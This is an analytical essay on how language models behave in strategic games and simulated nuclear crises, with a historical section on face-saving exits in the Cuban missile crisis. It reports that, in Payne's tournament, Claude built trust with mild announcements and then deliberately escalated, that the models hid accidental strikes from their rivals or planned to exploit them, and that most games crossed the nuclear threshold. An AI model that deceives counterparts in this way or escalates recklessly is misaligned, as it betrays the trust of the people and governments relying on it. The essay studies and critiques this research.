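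Embrey and colleagues found that this threshold helps explain how often people cooperate at the start. They designed a four-round game and an eight-round game with different payoffs but the same threshold, and first-round cooperation was similar in both. So people may cooperate more in long games because there is more to gain, not because they fail to reason backwards.

The models' textbook reasoning is therefore valid, but backward induction assumes that each side is sure the other will reason the same way, which may be false. That assumption may be justified when a model plays a copy of itself, but not when it advises Arda about Belmar. If there is even a modest chance that Belmar will return restraint, Arda could lose most of its potential gains by attacking in round one.

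Real disputes also rarely have a last round. If Arda and Belmar both withdraw their ships from the reef for a six-month fish survey, they will still be neighbours after it ends. A model that treats the end of the survey as the last round might advise Arda to send its ships back early, before Belmar does the same.

### Tournaments with room for retaliation

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test of conditional restraint, because a player can respond to an attack. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments between models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models how likely a match was to end after each round. Successful players multiplied from one phase to the next, and unsuccessful ones died out.

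When the chance of the game ending was 10% or 25%, future moves mattered enough to sustain restraint. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85% and 77% of its moves, respectively, and GPT-4o mini on 88% and 87%. At 75%, future moves no longer mattered enough. Gemini cooperated on 2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini still cooperated on 96%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

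GPT-4o mini usually retaliated when another player exploited it and the match continued, but most matches ended before it had the chance. The 75% chance of ending made its threat of retaliation nearly worthless. In one explanation, it mentioned that chance and then cooperated anyway to "foster trust".

Payne and Alloui-Cros see Gemini's switch as evidence of strategic reasoning, and the size of the change supports that interpretation. The population results are less certain because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The two models also earned almost the same per move at 75%, with 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini.

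The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. The models played competitive games in similar ways but differed widely in games of cooperation, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The options were labelled with neutral letters, so these differences did not come from words such as "cooperate".

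A model's response to its opponent's last move is better evidence of restraint than its overall cooperation rate. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after each move.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

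The first three models responded to restraint with restraint and punished attacks. GPT-5 Nano attacked almost regardless of what its opponent did. Llama cooperated more often after an attack than after restraint, so an opponent could do better by attacking it.

These games had a known end, usually after ten rounds, but not every model attacked from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. This resembles experienced human play. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the other side could no longer retaliate. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it didn't apply backward induction.

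The gap between 1.5% and 71.5% partly reflects different tests. GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as fixed strategies, while Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, two other large models tested the same way as Opus, were much closer to its rate, cooperating 56.2% and 48.4% of the time.

Cooperation also changed between versions from the same company. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's "Flash" line, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. A foreign ministry that had tested GPT-4o Mini could not rely on those results after upgrading to GPT-5 Mini. It would have to test each new version again, including how the model responds when a rival breaks a limit.

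## What models did in simulated nuclear crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight countries through two simulated weeks, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five models in Rivera's study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

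Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, is more useful for studying bargaining because it separates announcements from actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself.

### How the game worked

Payne based the two rival states loosely on the superpowers around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each model receives a profile of the leader it plays, an assessment of the rival and a briefing on the crisis.

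The models chose their moves simultaneously from 30 options. Payne described the options to them in words and hid the number he had given each one. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). The table shows some of the others.

| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions |
| 40 | Hold large military exercises |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
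| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 350 | Target the rival's forces and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

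Each model's public announcement is cheap talk. According to Payne's account of the decision process, the rival sees the announcement only on the next turn, together with the action, but another of his appendices implies that it arrives sooner.

If a model chooses a nuclear option, the software sometimes replaces that choice with an option one to three steps higher. The chance of this accident is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose choice was replaced is told that this was an accident.

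### What the rules and briefings rewarded

On each turn, the side whose action scores higher gains territory in proportion to the difference. If Alpha launches a full-scale assault (80) while Beta holds exercises (40), Alpha gains territory in proportion to the 40-point difference. If Beta had returned its forces to their starting positions instead, it would have lost about twice as much.

A game ends when one side is 5 points ahead, when a side surrenders, when both choose all-out war on the same turn, or when time runs out. "Territory" stands for advantage of any kind, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the score has no bargaining range. The players also can't end a game by agreeing on a settlement. Fighting wears down both armies. If both sides make tactical nuclear strikes, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces that turn, but surviving forces don't count towards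 victory.

Payne's seven briefings also all describe severe consequences for losing or backing down, and none mentions anything to gain from a settlement. In a contest over mineral deposits, whoever holds more territory after 15 turns wins everything. In a test of alliance leadership, backing down will make allies defect. In a first-strike scenario, the side that attacks first "will likely survive and dominate", and success requires "decisive nuclear action".

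Payne writes that he expected the models to seek their state's security but did not make this aim explicit. A model could reasonably have read the briefings as instructions to win.

### Announcements and actions

GPT-5.2 acted within 50 points of its announcement 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. When their actions differed from their announcements, Claude usually did more than it had announced, GPT-5.2 usually did less, and Gemini did more about as often as it did less.

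A fifty-point margin is generous at the lower end of the scale, where a player that announced exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as having kept its word.

Payne also breaks down Claude's signal-action gap by the level of the action it took.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
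| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

He concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it once the crisis turned nuclear. On the last turn of one 40-turn game, for example, Claude announced it would move tactical weapons forward (175) but instead threatened GPT-5.2's cities (850).

Part of this pattern comes from sorting the moves by how aggressive the actions were. A player that chose its announcements and actions at random would also seem to go further than it announced when its actions were very aggressive, because the announcements paired with those actions would usually be milder. Sorting the moves by announcement would be a better test, because a rival has to judge how much to trust an announcement.

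Claude's reasoning is better evidence that it meant to deceive. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short account for general readers, quotes a passage in which Claude noted that its rival probably expected more restraint and added that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

Payne found that Claude's rivals failed to adjust to it, even though they had the information they needed. On every turn, each model saw the other's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and the software kept a longer record of major betrayals. GPT-5.2 wrote in one assessment that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them", but in another it attributed the gaps between Claude's announcements and actions to "poor self-calibration". GPT-5.2's forecasts of its rivals' actions were too low by 43 points on average, and 11% of them were too low by at least 200. This resembles the gap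 described earlier between identifying what someone believes and predicting what they will do.

Models sometimes seemed to show insight into a rival when they were repeating their briefing. GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's leadership profile suggested dramatic gestures and "dangerously high risk tolerance", and Payne lists this among assessments that emerged organically. But Alpha's intelligence assessment of Beta's leader already contained nearly the same words. Gemini was also repeating the profile it had received when it commented on its own "intuitive with bravado" style. Each model did keep its own style whichever state it played, but a model that repeats a profile hasn't shown that it understands its rival.

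### Restraint with and without a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table shows wins against other models and the average level of each model's actions.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
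| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint, writing in one game, "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available." Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and GPT-5.2 lost to every other model it met.

Across the tournament, GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), compared with Claude's 34, but it often failed to act on them. In the open-ended games, its rivals had reason to see its restraint as passivity. Payne describes this as the wrong kind of credibility, because the rivals trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back.

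GPT-5.2 behaved the same way against a copy of itself, but the result was very different. The game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the territorial balance ended 0.48 points from zero. Payne calls this a stalemate produced by mutual passivity, though a foreign ministry might consider it the best result of the tournament.

GPT-5.2 escalated when a game had a deadline. On the final turn of the contest over minerals, it was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was far ahead of GPT-5.2 on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude expected a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won.

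Payne argues that GPT-5.2 sometimes exploited its reputation for restraint. His main example is a game in which it attacked Gemini on turn 19 of 20. But on that turn GPT-5.2 truthfully announced the action it chose, several tactical nuclear strikes (725). If Gemini could see the announcement only afterwards, the attack was a surprise because of the game's rules.

Backward induction partly predicts escalation near a known last turn, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models also knew that the open-ended games stopped after 40 turns. Two of those games lasted that long. GPT-5.2 played in both and didn't launch a nuclear attack at the end of either.

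Payne never ran the same scenario both with and without a deadline in the tournament. The alliance and power-transition scenarios were always open-ended. The minerals, first-strike, regime-survival and military-standoff scenarios always had deadlines, and some of those scenarios also described national destruction. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to those descriptions rather than to the deadlines.

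The minerals scenario is some evidence that the deadline mattered. It threatened neither side with destruction, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games. But that scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated when no deadline was enforced. Those rounds would be the closest to a fair comparison, but his list of the tournament's open-ended games doesn't include them.

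### Where the models drew the nuclear line

At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. At least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76% of games. The table shows how often each model crossed each threshold.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out war (1000) |
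|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Its 14% comes from two games in which it chose 950 and 725, but the accident rule raised both moves to 1000. Accidents may have inflated the other columns too. Payne's threshold for tactical use also includes the moves at 850 and 950, although he worded both as threats. A game could therefore count towards the 95% without either model deciding to fire a nuclear weapon, but the models' reasoning makes clear that they often did decide to.

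One scoring rule also gave the models a reason to cross the nuclear threshold. A threat against cities gained no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat (350) until either side had made a move at 450 or above. Payne intended the rule to make strategic threats more credible once a state had shown it would use nuclear weapons.

One of Payne's examples of a bad forecast depends on the accident rule. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final warning (950), which is a threat, and an accident turned it into an attack that caused annihilation. Payne presents Gemini's forecast as a catastrophic misreading. Gemini underestimated how severe the threat would be, but it correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose a threat.

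Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once, on turn 4 of the first-strike scenario, after being briefed that hesitation meant annihilation. Claude received a similar briefing in another game but questioned it, because its intelligence on the rival had "significant gaps" and acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their starting positions, and later won. This is the tournament's best example of a model doubting the premise of its briefing, which is one of the more useful things an adviser can do.

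Payne gives two different accounts of how the models viewed the first use of nuclear weapons. The paper reports that every model treated the first nuclear strike as different in kind from conventional war, while *Shall we play a game?* says all three treated battlefield nuclear weapons as just another step in escalation. Both could be right, since a model may describe the nuclear threshold as important and then cross it with little hesitation.

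The models mostly stopped short of destroying cities. Schelling expected limits within nuclear war to be harder to hold than the line between conventional and nuclear war. A high limit also leaves little room for error. When GPT-5.2 chose level 950, an accidental escalation of one step was enough to start an all-out war.

Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also suggests that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, because the world has seen few crises severe enough to test it. No people played the same game, so the tournament results can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

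### Concessions and threats

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their choices).

Payne suggests that training may leave models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Another possibility is that a model that refused to withdraw 50 kilometres was just playing to win. Under his rules, a concession always loses more territory than returning to the starting positions does, and the briefings warned against backing down.

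That doesn't explain why the models never made a symbolic gesture. At −5, it would have cost almost nothing more than the starting positions did. GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns trying to avoid a war with its own copy, and neither side made one. (The next section asks what a good exit looks like and whether models can design one.)

Rivals seldom backed down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 moves at nuclear level (125 or higher). *Shall we play a game?* applies this figure to tactical nuclear use alone, but elsewhere gives 18% and 14% (4 of 28 cases) for tactical use. The if-then threats had a similar success rate, with de-escalation following 77 of 285 (27%). Claude carried out its threats more reliably than GPT-5.2, but their threats succeeded at nearly the same rate (29% and 27%).

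Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he measures whether the rival stepped back, which fits compellence better. Suppose Arda threatens to strike if Belmar advances any further, and Belmar stays where it is. The threat deterred Belmar, but Payne would count it as a failure because Belmar did not step back. The paper also doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated after ordinary moves, so readers can't tell whether 25% is low.

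Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and gave models a chance to reassure the other side. No model ever told its rival about an accident, although the software informed the model concerned and invited it to consider doing so. Several instead planned to take advantage of the confusion, and Gemini wrote that it would exploit its new reputation as a "madman".

Rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this with the human bias of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. But a rival that assumed intent would usually have been right, because no more than about one in six nuclear-level moves was accidental (46 of at least 268). A claim that a strike had been a mistake would also not have been credible on its own, since a deliberate aggressor could have made the same claim.

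### Why the models escalated

One explanation is that models learned from text that favours coercion. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while few writers have examined how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

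Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible account but have not tested it. A model can repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. But the three models in Payne's tournament behaved very differently, though they presumably learned from much of the same strategic literature. That literature is also not entirely one-sided, since Schelling wrote at length about limits and ways to retreat.

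*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and asks whether cultural associations in another language's training text could strengthen restraint. If a model escalated less when it played the same game in Japanese, that would favour explanations based on training text, although the difference could also arise because training on human ratings may work unevenly across languages.

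League and Dawson suspect that the design of the game may lead models to escalate. They put models in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute, let each player set its own agenda, and had the players write their moves freely. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. They then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

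League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the models, so the result is tentative. But it fits Payne's rules, which rewarded the higher action, and his briefings, which required success. If the third version kept free-form moves, the result also suggests that models can escalate without a menu of violent options.

Models given the same goal can still act differently. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2, given the same warning about defecting allies, never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so the difference must come from the model.

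Payne attributes the difference to training on human ratings, which can favour conciliatory answers. He thinks this gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which deadlines could overcome. Even under a deadline, it described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and did not choose all-out war.

Rivera and colleagues' results offer some support for Payne's explanation. Elbaum and Panter recount that the model that escalated most was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings. But the explanation accounts for GPT-5.2's restraint better than for the other models' aggression. Claude and Gemini are also commercial assistants trained to give acceptable answers, and both made nuclear strikes in most of their games. Payne acknowledges that he can't prove his explanation without access to OpenAI's training details.

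A fourth source of escalation could arise when a model also decides what happens after each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication". If a player writes that it will "secure the strait", the model acting as referee might describe an armed clash, and the other players would then respond to the clash. This could have affected Rivera and colleagues' simulation, in which a model wrote the daily summary of events. It is much less likely to have affected Payne's, where fixed rules decided who gained territory.

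Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between models as wargames, because a wargame is meant to reveal how people decide under pressure and a game without people cannot do that. This is a good reason not to use Payne's tournament to predict what a real government would do, but it matters less for predicting how a model would behave as that government's adviser. League and Dawson add that people and AI systems may come to make such decisions together, in which case wargames would need to study the model's habits too.

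### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose to start with one scenario and one model, fixed at a single version so that updates cannot affect the result. They would independently vary whether the players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether the players set their own goals or receive them. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs.

Their design would separate the effect of the goals from that of the menu of options. It would reveal little about the effect of training, because the model stays the same throughout. To measure that, a tester would need at least three versions of an open model: one from before training on human ratings, one from after it, and one trained further on texts about wars that ended in compromise.

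| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive training text | Train the model further on de-escalation and settlement | It escalates less, even when told to win |
| The goal | Let players set their own goals | The same model escalates less |
| The menu | Let players write their own moves | The same model escalates less |
| Human ratings | Compare the model before and after that training | The two versions escalate at different rates under the same rules |

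The causes may also interact. An instruction to win might lead a model to draw on the most coercive parts of its training text, which might otherwise do little harm. Testers should therefore test every combination of causes, rather than only changing one at a time.

Payne's results also suggest running each scenario with and without a deadline, to find out what made GPT-5.2 escalate. They suggest adding to the scoring a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. If a model still never made a concession after these changes, it would have a problem that the current rules cannot explain.

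Newer versions have since replaced all three of Payne's models. Affonso's results, described earlier, show how sharply cooperation can change between versions from one company, so the tournament's figures may not apply to the successors. Faster tests can cover more models, such as the multiple-choice questions about nuclear decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), but they lose the interaction with a rival. (A later section covers multiple-choice advice.)

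### Whether a prompt can stop escalation

Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They used one small open model, Mistral-7B, and ran each condition ten times. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

The first change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The other changes each added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition was a summary of research on escalation. Another was an instruction for the model to write privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response. A third was an instruction to write about de-escalation strategies.

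| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Using the lowest temperature and having the model reflect on de-escalation each cut violent escalation by more than 80%. With the original prompt, the model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or about six across eight countries and ten runs. The reflection reduced that to zero.

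Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because its developers had done less than others to train it to avoid harmful answers. The size of the effect is encouraging for an official who wants a calmer simulation, but it is weaker evidence that the model exercised judgement.

Lowering the temperature cannot have improved Mistral-7B's understanding, because it only makes the model choose its most likely words more often. The result shows that the model's most likely moves were milder than its less likely ones, and that much of the violence came from random sampling.

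The prompts are more informative. The research summary had the smallest effect, though it should have helped a good deal if the model had lacked knowledge about escalation and been able to use it. The largest effect came from telling the model to think about de-escalating, but that comes close to telling it what to do, so the result looks more like obedience than judgement. The prompt to reflect on objectives and risk didn't name the desired answer so directly, so its 28% effect is perhaps the best sign of judgement in the experiment.

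Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that disarmed in front of an invader would have scored well. They also used only the scenario that begins without an attack, so the model never faced a situation where holding back was likely to be a mistake.

In League and Dawson's third game, Red received an order to get its way, and nuclear war followed. This may show the same obedience leading to escalation instead of calm. A government could get either victory or calm from the same model, depending on which it asked for, without learning whether it had asked for the right thing.

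The reef dispute could serve as a test. In one version, Belmar sends two more patrol boats and offers talks. In another, it lands troops and ignores every protest. The tester would give the model the reflection on de-escalation in both versions and ask what Arda should do. A model with judgement would suggest a way to end the dispute in the first version and would at least consider a credible threat in the second. The tester would then replace the reflection with an order to win. In the first version, a good adviser should still warn Arda that it could lose more by escalating than the reef is worth.

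## Concessions and face-saving exits

An adviser that tells Arda the reef is not worth a war still has to find a way for Arda's president to withdraw the coast guard. The president has vowed never to do so under pressure, so how the withdrawal looks matters as well as what Arda loses by it.

A concession is something of value that a side gives up, such as some of its fishing rights. In a compromise, both sides make concessions and settle somewhere between their demands. A side surrenders when it stops resisting and accepts the rival's terms. These terms describe what a side gives up, while a face-saving exit limits the damage to its public standing and can accompany any of the three. Arda could use a fish survey as a pretext for handing over the entire reef, or it could keep half and still be humiliated if Belmar's president boasted about taking the rest.

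### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the standard account in *On Face-Work* (1955). He defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the part he has taken in an encounter. Someone who runs away loses face if he has posed as brave, but not if he never made that claim. He also observed that people normally protect each other's face. A host, for example, may pretend not to notice that a guest has spilled wine.

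Unlike someone at a dinner party, a government has to satisfy several audiences at once, including its voters, its allies and its rival, and what satisfies one may offend another. The rival also has less reason to be tactful than a dinner guest does. Belmar's president, for example, may win votes by humiliating Arda.

People will pay to restore lost face. The psychologist Bert Brown (1968) had teenage boys play a bargaining game in which an opponent exploited them. The boys then received comments supposedly from an audience. Those who heard they had looked foolish were more likely to retaliate than those whom the audience had praised for playing fair, even when retaliating cost them more.

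### When a leader will accept a retreat

Suppose Arda's president values fighting at −6. Leaving the reef is worth −3 in substance and −5 in public humiliation, a total of −8, so the president fights. If a fish survey provides a face-saving reason to leave and reduces the humiliation to −1, leaving is worth −4 and the president agrees to leave, even though the substantive loss is the same.

More generally, if fighting costs *w*, the loss of substance costs *s* and the humiliation costs *h*, the president retreats when

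*s* + *h* < *w*.

With *s* = 3 and *w* = 6, the humiliation has to fall below 3. Belmar could instead leave the humiliation at 5 and reduce the loss of substance below 1, but it would then have to give back more than two-thirds of what Arda stood to lose. With the survey, Belmar gets the whole reef, and the main drawback is that its president cannot celebrate.

A face-saving exit cannot help if the obstacle is the concession itself. If Arda's loss from giving up the reef were 7, the president would fight however Belmar worded its offer. An adviser therefore has to work out whether the loss of the reef or the loss of face is stopping the retreat, and a rival has reasons to misrepresent both.

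### How a vow closes the exit

The vow makes Arda's threat credible by making retreat more humiliating. Suppose it raises the humiliation from 1 to 5. A face-saving exit works by removing the same 4 points that made the threat credible.

If Belmar knows from the start that a survey would bring the humiliation back down to 1, the vow commits Arda to nothing. Arda therefore has a reason to deny that any exit exists while it is still trying to make Belmar back down. Belmar has the opposite interest, so it should prepare an exit early. An adviser to Arda will find it hard to decide when to mention an exit, because doing so too soon weakens the threat, but waiting too long may mean the first shots have already been fired.

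Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a negotiator who concedes needs an excuse that persuades his opponent as well as his own side, or the opponent will expect him to concede again. The survey may satisfy Arda's voters, but Belmar knows why the ships left. It may try the same pressure at the next reef unless Arda can give a reason why this one was different.

### Cuba, October 1962

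The Cuban missile crisis ended with a face-saving exit for each leader. Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of his advisers wanted an air strike, which would have killed Soviet soldiers and left Khrushchev to choose between retaliating and accepting a public defeat. Kennedy instead announced that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons. He called this a "quarantine", since a blockade is an act of war, and he let food and fuel through. Khrushchev could comply without a fight by turning back the ships carrying weapons, and he did. But the quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba.

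Khrushchev had said that Soviet weapons were in Cuba to protect it from an American invasion. In a private letter on 26 October, he suggested that if the United States promised not to invade, the need for Soviet "military specialists" on the island would disappear. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly took up the first proposal. He offered to end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion once the weapons had left under United Nations supervision. This let Khrushchev present the withdrawal as a success, because the missiles' stated purpose had been to protect Cuba. When Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, he referred to "the arms which you described as offensive", which avoided agreeing that they were offensive.

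Kennedy's exit was to keep his concession on the Jupiter missiles secret. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would leave Turkey. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said that this would take four or five months and that the president could not discuss it publicly without damaging NATO. The Jupiters were outdated, and American submarines could take over their role, so removing them gave up little of military value. Appearing to trade away an ally's defences under threat would have done more harm, and secrecy avoided that. When Khrushchev tried to record the promise in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. The missiles were gone by the end of April 1963.

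The settlement was therefore a compromise. The promise not to invade gave Khrushchev a public reason to retreat. The promise about the Jupiters was a real concession by Kennedy, and keeping it secret saved his face.

Secrecy also hurt Khrushchev, who could not mention the Jupiters when China accused him of capitulating. Fidel Castro, who fared worse, learned of the agreement from the news and refused to admit inspectors, so Kennedy never formalised the pledge. The exit's importance is also open to dispute. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet archives, argued in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997) that Khrushchev decided to retreat before Dobrynin's report of the Jupiter promise reached him. If so, fear of war and the public pledge were enough without the concession.

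### What a model would have to infer

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who was advising Kennedy, said on 27 October that what mattered to Khrushchev was being able to say, "I saved Cuba. I stopped an invasion." Thompson started from Khrushchev's public justification and looked for an outcome that would appear to fulfil it.

A model advising Kennedy would have to make that inference and several others about the Jupiters. It would have to see that the missiles mattered more as a symbol than as weapons, that the damage would come from NATO seeing a trade, and that a private promise would avoid it. It would also have to judge whether Khrushchev would trust an unwritten promise, and whether a concession he could never announce was worth anything to him. A briefing would probably contain most of the facts, but with nothing to connect them. The Jupiters' age would be in a military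 annex and the alliance's worries in a diplomatic cable.

The case is so famous that a model may answer any test on it from memory, and the published record is also misleading. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) presented the removal of the Jupiters as something his brother already wanted, not as part of a bargain. Its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit deal from the text. Two decades of writing about the crisis therefore gave too much credit to firmness. Later histories corrected this account, but other secret concessions may never have been revealed, so a model trained on published text will probably see too few of them.

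The other half of the task is noticing when a rival is looking for a way out, as Khrushchev was in his letter of 26 October. The closest evidence comes from arguments on Reddit. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers and a specially trained model read 84 conversations one comment at a time and raised an alarm if they expected a personal attack. By the second round, people were about as accurate as the model but raised false alarms in 15.6% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the model. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms, compared with 24% of the people's. People seem to have sensed which arguments were about to calm down, although they also missed more of the real attacks.

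The model, Gemma 2 9B, was small, and its training rewarded it for detecting immediate tension. Kim and colleagues reduced its false alarms without making it less accurate by having the system generate possible next comments and wait if some suggested a recovery. A crisis adviser could similarly draft the messages a rival might send next before it recommends a response to the latest one.

### Tests on the missile crisis

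Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, tested whether a model would reproduce the course of the crisis. The model proposed moves for each leader in turn, up to four in all, and an evaluator scored every possible ending. A conventional program then worked backwards from the scores to find the best path. Jansen and Pehlke ran this 60 times and compared the results with a four-step version of events: the quarantine, public resistance with private willingness to talk, the exchange of assurances, and the withdrawal.

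Overall, 56 of the 60 paths counted as de-escalation. The third step, where the assurances belong, matched much less often, with the model de-escalating in 26 of the 60 runs. Even a match is weak evidence about face-saving exits, because the scoring only sorted moves into escalate, signal, de-escalate or wait. A humiliating withdrawal and a carefully disguised one would both count as de-escalation.

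*From Script to Stage*, mentioned earlier, is closer to a test of memory. Its experiment began with the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis". The scoring measured how closely the actions and the outcome matched history, so a model that found a better settlement than the real one would have lost marks.

### Warmth and dominance in a large competition

Most experiments on concessions are about prices and contracts. The largest, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. The agents completed 180,098 negotiations with each other about a table, a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

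Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. A higher agreement rate can outweigh worse terms. For example, if a failed negotiation earns nothing, an agent that earns 5 points per deal and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages 4.5 points per negotiation, while one that earns 6 points per deal but reaches a deal only 60% of the time averages 3.6.

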